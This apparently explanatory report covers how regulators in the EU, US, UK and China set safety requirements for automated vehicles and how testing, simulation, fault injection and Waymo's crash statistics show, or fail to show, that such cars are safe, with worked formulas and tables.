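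The maker also has to set its own limit for the remaining risk. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would reach ten million hours in about 11 months, so this limit would allow it roughly one death a year. A maker may use another measure if it can show that the result is no more dangerous than comparable human-driven transport. A rate as low as 10⁻⁷ is very hard to confirm before deployment.

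### How close is too close to avoid?

For some situations the EU regulation does set numbers. The clearest example concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead of the automated one. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the difference in speed, is more than

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

when the other vehicle has moved more than 30 cm into the lane. Here v is the difference in speed, β the car's braking, ρ the time before it starts to brake and τ the time its brakes take to build up to full force.

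The formula is the car's stopping distance relative to the other vehicle, divided by the speed difference v. The car covers vρ before it brakes. Full braking would then take v²/(2β) to remove the speed difference. Because braking builds up evenly over the time τ, the car covers about vτ/2 more, as if it had waited τ/2 before braking fully.

For a car with belted passengers, the regulation assumes β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is

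16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 s,

which is a gap of about 27 m. If passengers are standing or unbelted, the regulation assumes much gentler braking of 2.4 m/s², with τ = 0.12 s.

| Speed difference | Belted: time | Belted: gap | Standing or unbelted: time | Standing or unbelted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 0.74 s | 2.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 7.9 m | 1.90 s | 16 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27 m | 3.63 s | 61 m |

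A driverless shuttle with standing passengers therefore has a weaker duty to avoid a crash. If a vehicle cuts in 40 m ahead while travelling 60 km/h slower, the formula requires a car with belted passengers to avoid a crash but does not require the shuttle to do so.

The threshold leaves almost no time to correct a perception error. The other vehicle has to be visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cuts in, and the car must then start braking within a tenth of a second. If the car brakes half a second late because its software first assigns the other vehicle to the next lane, the two collide at a relative speed of 36 km/h. The requirement applies in all weather. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 2.33 seconds instead of 1.64, so it has to begin slowing before the other vehicle crosses the line, steer around it, or stay off such roads in the rain.

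The regulation also protects traffic that has priority at a junction. It assumes that a driver on the main road takes 1.5 seconds to react and should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the time to collision must therefore be at least 13.4/(2 × 3) + 1.5, or about 3.7 seconds. By this reasoning, an automated car at a stop sign should not pull out if a vehicle approaching at that speed is less than about 50 m away.

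### The United States

No federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general federal standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. They do not have to prove to NHTSA that the driving software can handle a stop sign. NHTSA's main power is to investigate defects and seek recalls after deployment.

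This arrangement lets companies start sooner, but part of the evidence then comes from driving on public roads. Federal crash reporting helps only if there is a crash, and there was none in the school-bus cases.

The federal approach is still mostly voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and will take comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters cover safety cases, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. Many of these topics have come up in incidents over the past three years. The United States also supported the UN texts, so it has to consider GTR 26, which it could apply through self-certification. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require developers to prepare a safety case under federal law and would limit the states' power to set their own requirements for automated vehicles.

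For now, states decide which companies may run cars without a human driver on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for driverless testing and for deployment, and a company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. A permit gives the state a faster remedy than a recall. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco collision, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Neither step required proof of a defect under federal law. But a permit protects people only in the state that issued it, and some states require much less.

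### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 but has not finished the rules needed to make it work. The Act requires safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It sets up three layers of control: vehicle authorisation, operator licensing and supervision of vehicles in use. In *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary from July, the lawyer Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval and notes that secondary legislation and guidance on all three layers were still to come. The government says it aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots before then.

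The British design has an advantage over approval of the vehicle type alone, because the operator's licence can also cover staffing and procedures. Many of the failures described earlier involved the service around the vehicle, such as the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin or the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

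For a safe stop, the EU asks for "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. The Chinese standard is more specific. If the person in a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to reach the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop within its lane. An inspector can test the Chinese rule much more easily, but it gives less guidance for a road with no usable roadside.

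| Rules | Who decides before deployment | What the maker has to show | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Safety management system, safety case, tests | Adopted at the end of January 2027 unless too many members object |
| EU 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Safety concept, management system, listed and additional scenarios | In force, with a yearly cap except for valet parking |
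| US federal law | No prior approval | Compliance with general vehicle standards, certified by the maker | No rule specific to automated driving; guidance under revision |
| California | Two state agencies | Compliance with permit conditions | In force |
| UK Act of 2024 | Government, for vehicles and operators | Safety equal to a careful and competent driver | Detailed rules still in preparation |
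| China GB 44721-2026 | National authorities | Compliance with a detailed standard | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 |

### Broad duties or fixed tests

As defenders of safety-case standards argue, no fixed test can cover open roads. A fixed number can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under the EU regulation, for example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and the car cannot avoid a collision, it must slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. The Waymo taxi that hit a girl in Santa Monica slowed from about 17 mph to 6, a reduction of some 18 km/h, so it would have narrowly failed. A car that approached at 45 km/h and hit her at 25 would have passed, although the impact would have been far more dangerous. The regulation partly addresses this problem with a broad duty to anticipate risks, including pedestrians hidden from view.

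Broad duties also still apply when the technology changes. A rule that required a separate module for reading signs would exclude end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need separate rules, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. These difficulties also weaken the usual safety case, because a maker cannot argue separately that perception works and that planning works. Tests of the whole car are therefore more valuable for these systems.

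The case for fixed tests is strongest where many authorities enforce the same rule. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept one another's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive an approval must have the required expertise, the British delegate answered that only those that grant one must. A maker could therefore take its safety case to the least demanding authority and sell in all the other countries. A numerical minimum in the regulation would limit how lenient that authority could be. Without one, every authority that grants approvals needs equally strict assessors, who will take years to train.

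A requirement also has little effect if nobody has to check that it is met. According to a British paper of September 2026, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessment, and some provisions for assessment match no requirement. The UN group can correct this in its second phase of work, which will run for at least two years. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document of 13 November 2026 that explains what evidence makers should provide. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, sensibly treats the rules as the beginning of a framework rather than as proof that the technology works.

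Some proposals would move further towards judging a company's processes. The Netherlands has suggested an audited management system for AI that would remove the need for product-specific AI tests and new approvals for updated models. This would save a lot of repeated work, but Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update, at a company that already had safety boards and monitoring. A short compulsory test after each major update, with a stopped school bus, a covered stop sign and a closed lane, would take little work by comparison and might have caught the fault.

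A law probably works better if it uses both methods, as the EU regulation does, with fixed tests for common situations and a safety case for the rest. The rest includes cases where remote help fails to arrive, and the UK has suggested that the UN group may need new requirements for these. Neither method automatically informs the public. Under the UN rules, an authority or assessor reviews the safety case, so passengers will usually learn that somebody accepted the evidence but won't be able to read it themselves.

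## How much testing can show

An authority that reviews a safety case has to judge how much the evidence proves. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can drive for years without one and still not know whether its cars are safe enough. Developers therefore also use scenario tests, simulation and deliberately caused faults to answer narrower questions much sooner.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives for T hours without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per hour and the deaths are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is

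e^(−λT).

To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%. That requires λT to be at least ln 20, which is about 3, so

T ≈ 3/λ.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, T is 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 mph. If one death occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 1.2 billion miles, even if the cars are safe enough.

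The rule also works for more common events.

| Claim | Needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 30 million hours |
| Fewer than one stop sign run in 100,000 approaches | 300,000 approaches |
| Fewer than one failed emergency stop in 1,000 | 3,000 emergency stops |

In the earlier stop-sign safety case, the 300,000 simulated approaches were therefore just enough to support the claim, provided that the simulator matched the road. The 200 successful stops on the test track support only the weaker claim that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

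The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) cites a much higher estimate of about 11 billion miles. An estimate that large makes sense if the aim is to show a modest improvement on human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and automated cars have 20% fewer. Over 750 million miles, we would expect 7.5 fatal crashes for human drivers and 6 for automated cars, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over 11 billion miles, we would expect 110 and 88, a difference about twice as large as chance variation would typically produce.

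A driving record is also evidence about the particular software that produced it. The Japanese carmakers' association notes that a developer who modifies the system has to repeat the long-distance testing. At Waymo's reported pace of over four million miles a week, 750 million miles would take about three and a half years, longer than any software release stays in use. Restarting the count after every small change would be too strict, because most of the driving stays the same. But mileage alone cannot show how much of the old record still applies after an update such as the one that caused the school-bus fault.

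### Scenarios and the careful driver

Scenario testing assesses automated vehicles in chosen situations rather than over many miles of driving. A Japanese framework for this testing, which is an industry proposal rather than a law, starts from a UN principle that automated vehicles should not cause injury or death in accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Developers have to define both "reasonably foreseeable" and "preventable" in numbers.

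To decide which situations are foreseeable, researchers record real traffic and measure, for example, how fast and how close other vehicles are when they cut in. They estimate how often each combination occurs and keep those above a probability threshold. To decide which crashes are preventable, they simulate a competent and careful driver in the same situations. If that driver could have avoided the crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

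The model driver for a cut-in has these properties:

| Property | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement that counts as a cut-in | More than 0.375 m | Normal weaving of vehicles within their lanes |
| Time to judge it dangerous | 0.4 s | Driving-simulator tests with 20 people |
| Delay before the car begins to slow | 0.75 s | Value used by Japanese police and courts |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s | Emergency-braking tests |
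| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 183 drivers with safe-driving training |

These choices make the framework's model driver a fairly demanding standard. Ordinary drivers in the braking tests reached only 0.689 g, less than the framework assumes. In the simulator, people took about 0.8 seconds to judge their first cut-in and 0.4 seconds once they expected one, and the framework uses 0.4 seconds.

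Even so, the model is less demanding in one respect than the EU rule on cut-ins. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the formula in the previous section gives this driver a threshold of

16.7/(2 × 7.6) + 0.75 + 0.3 ≈ 2.15 s,

compared with 1.64 seconds for a car under the EU regulation, mainly because the EU allows the car only a tenth of a second to respond. The two clocks start at slightly different moments, and the Japanese framework also gives its driver an automatic emergency brake, which would lower the figure. But a crash that one set of rules requires a car to avoid could still count as unpreventable under the other.

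Under the framework, testers introduce misreadings by adding "perception disturbances" to a traffic scenario. A disturbance can make the car miss something or detect something that is not there. Its strength is based on weather statistics or legal limits, such as the 50 m visibility below which Japanese roads close. Testers judge the whole system rather than each sensor. For example, they might let low sun wash out a stop sign while another car crosses. The automated car could miss the sign but still pass the test by braking for the other car. That result would be evidence that the car fails safely, but not that it corrects its reading of the sign.

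The framework's main advantage over mileage is that testers can repeat dangerous situations at will and know which ones they have covered. Its list of traffic situations has been checked against German, American and Japanese crash data. However, it excludes events that are unforeseeable or that the model driver could not prevent, and its tests of vehicle control leave out flooding, which led to one of Waymo's recalls. It also excludes "pre-critical" situations, in which a hazard is developing but not yet immediate, on the grounds that anticipation is a matter for competition between carmakers. The framework includes blocked views, but its tests would arguably not cover whether the Waymo taxi in Santa Monica should have slowed for the queue beside the school.

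### Simulation and its match with reality

Developers run most scenarios in simulation because a simulated crash hurts nobody. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that has realistic background traffic and can estimate a crash rate. The paper reports about 6,000 runs testing the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The simulated vehicle crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers.

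The simulator gave the planner the true positions of other road users and the true state of the traffic lights. The test contained no misreadings, so a planner that did well might still fail with real sensors. The poor result is more informative, because it shows that the planner needs improvement however good its perception becomes, provided the simulated traffic behaves realistically.

To include perception, a simulator has to produce realistic camera images, lidar points and radar echoes, and developers have to check them against real recordings. The Japanese framework has separate guidelines for this, covering both the sensors in general and the particular disturbances. To check the stop sign case, engineers could drive towards a real sign in low sun, recreate the approach in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the same detector first finds the sign in each case.

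Suppose the real distance is 55 m and the simulated one is 75 m. At 30 mph, with the 30 m braking distance used throughout, the real car has 1.9 seconds to correct a mistake and the simulated car has 3.4, so every simulated test of self-correction in low sun would be too easy. The engineers should also compare how long the runs of missed frames last. A simulator that passes both checks in low sun could still be inaccurate in snow.

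### Causing faults on purpose

Testing self-correction requires an error, which testers can create through fault injection. They can disconnect a camera, freeze its image, shift its position by a few degrees or delete the stop sign from the car's list of objects. They then record whether the car detects the error, how long it takes, and where it stops. In simulation, the Keio researchers disabled a lidar and several radars, and Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty commands.

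Fault injection can greatly reduce the mileage problem. Suppose a front camera fails once in 10,000 hours, and the car stops safely in all of 3,000 tests with a failed camera. By the rule of three, its response fails less than once in 1,000 times. The rate of dangerous camera failures is then below

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

a result that would otherwise take 30 million hours of driving. The calculation depends on two conditions. The developer has to know how often cameras really fail, and the 3,000 tests have to cover the speeds, traffic and weather in which they fail. Repeating one test 3,000 times on an empty track would show very little.

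The result also covers only one kind of fault. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco had no broken parts, so a test programme that only disconnected sensors and computers would have missed its problem. Testers should also make the software misread events, for example by having it record a frontal collision as a side impact, and check whether the car stays put, though they can do this only for errors somebody has thought of.

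### Combining perception and planning failures

Developers can test perception and planning separately, but they also need to know how often the two together lead to a crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model for estimating this. A simulated car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, is driving faster or slower than 15 m/s (34 mph), and faces a hazard that requires braking. The team used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves between these states.

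When a hazard appears, perception may miss it for a while, and planning, which here includes any safety monitors, may respond badly to it. A crash counts as serious in a fast state and minor in a slow one. The table gives the chance of each kind of crash within 9,100 hours, just over a year of nonstop driving.

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
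| Perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000 | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| Planning fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | Just over 2% |
| Both: one hazard in 10,000, and a planning rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.8% | 3% |
| Both: one hazard in 10,000, and a planning rate of 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 1% |

Planning seems to matter much more than perception, but the two inputs are not directly comparable because, as Popov and colleagues acknowledge, one is a chance per hazard and the other is a rate over time. They also say their perception figures are probably very optimistic.

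The first two rows also assume, in perception's favour, that the car always detects an overlooked hazard after a short delay and never crashes during that delay. The delay averages 0.8 seconds when the car is driving fast between intersections. This assumption does not cover a stop sign that the car never detects.

Popov and colleagues also found that crashes in which perception and planning both failed at the same hazard were rare, and they present this as an example of "defense in depth". They did let planning fail more often after a late detection, by a factor of up to a thousand in some runs. But they chose these values themselves because they had no data to measure them from.

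If perception and planning each fail at one hazard in 10,000, the arithmetic is the same as for the two brake channels described earlier. If 1% of each system's failures come from causes they share, such as a wrong map that both rely on, joint failures are about a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the two were independent. Developers cannot use the model to find out how large that share is. It is more useful early in a design, for deciding which failures to measure most carefully, and Popov and colleagues recommend it mainly for that.

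### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
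|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports. The ranges are approximate and based on those counts. They account for random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the human figures. The estimates have been stable as mileage has grown. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% at about 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million.

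Waymo's own staff made the comparison, but they used crash reports that federal rules require, published the data and described the method in peer-reviewed papers. Outsiders can repeat the calculation, although they have to trust the company's mileage figures.

The crash figures for human drivers come from police records for the same counties, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Because some crashes go unreported, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and adds them back. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate that may not fit each city.

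The choice of comparison also affects the results for each city. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its cars had similar rates in both cities, 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the human rate, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, some of them in old cars. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, took the age of the cars into account. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. There is no similar figure for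 attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Crash records therefore cannot yet show whether automated cars meet the legal standard of a competent and careful driver.

They also cannot yet give a separate result for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for one, as expected from the rule of three.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower; allowing only for chance in the Waymo count, the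 range is roughly 60% to 76%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance.

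*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated vehicles hit the car in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but a language model sorted the reports and could have missed some of these.

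Jang also identified problems in the data that affect other studies. About 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash caused an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is convincing, so empty cars probably account for only a small part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes.

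A second problem is that the written descriptions, which the companies supply, can omit police involvement. Using a standard similar to the IIHS standard, Jang's model classified nearly half of the crashes with police involvement as not worth reporting, almost always because the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, so they may have excluded some Waymo crashes that belonged in the count.

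The insurance trade group NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Crash rates can't be calculated for other companies because none of them publishes the necessary mileage. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 50 crashes that a person would have reported, Zoox had 10 and the remaining companies had 10 between them. Waymo's record therefore does not show how safe a competitor's cars are.

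The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on city streets. The reductions are large, and an outside group reached a similar figure by a different method. The exact percentages are less certain, and they do not apply to freeways, where the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still make the same mistake repeatedly. Human drivers crash for many reasons, including drink, fatigue and phones, and an automated car avoids most of them. That lowers the crash rate by far more than one new kind of error raises it.

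Suppose a fault makes the cars misread a certain sign once in a million miles, and one such misreading in 1,000 injures somebody. Over 271 million miles, the cars would be expected to misread the sign 271 times and cause 0.3 injury crashes as a result. Waymo had 183 injury crashes in total, and chance alone could change that number by more than 20, so nobody could find the fault in the crash rate. A school or a police force that saw several of the 271 misreadings would still have good reason to complain.

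Waymo pools the data from all its software releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. Pooling makes a short-lived fault even harder to find. A fault that lasts nine weeks at two million miles a week affects 18 million miles, less than 7% of the total.

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, so it is unlikely that the cars often drive into crossing traffic. But the crash record does not show how often they run a stop sign at an empty intersection, or whether they avoided a crash by reading the sign, correcting a mistake or braking for another car. Remote staff also helped with some of the driving, so the record describes the whole service rather than the car's ability to correct itself.

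The fallback affects the average even less, because cars seldom need it. Suppose a car has to make an emergency stop once in a million miles, one stop in 20 ends in a dangerous place, and one in ten of those leads to an injury. In 271 million miles, the fleet would make about 14 dangerous stops, and one or two of them would lead to injury crashes. A 5% failure rate would be unacceptable for a last safeguard, but making every stop safe would barely change the crash record.

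Some bad stops are missing from the record. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits its stopped car, but not if two other vehicles collide because one of them braked for the stopped car. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out a type of harm that a poor fallback is particularly likely to cause.

To test the fallback, outsiders would need to know how many times the cars had to stop themselves, how long each car took to detect the problem, and where it stopped.
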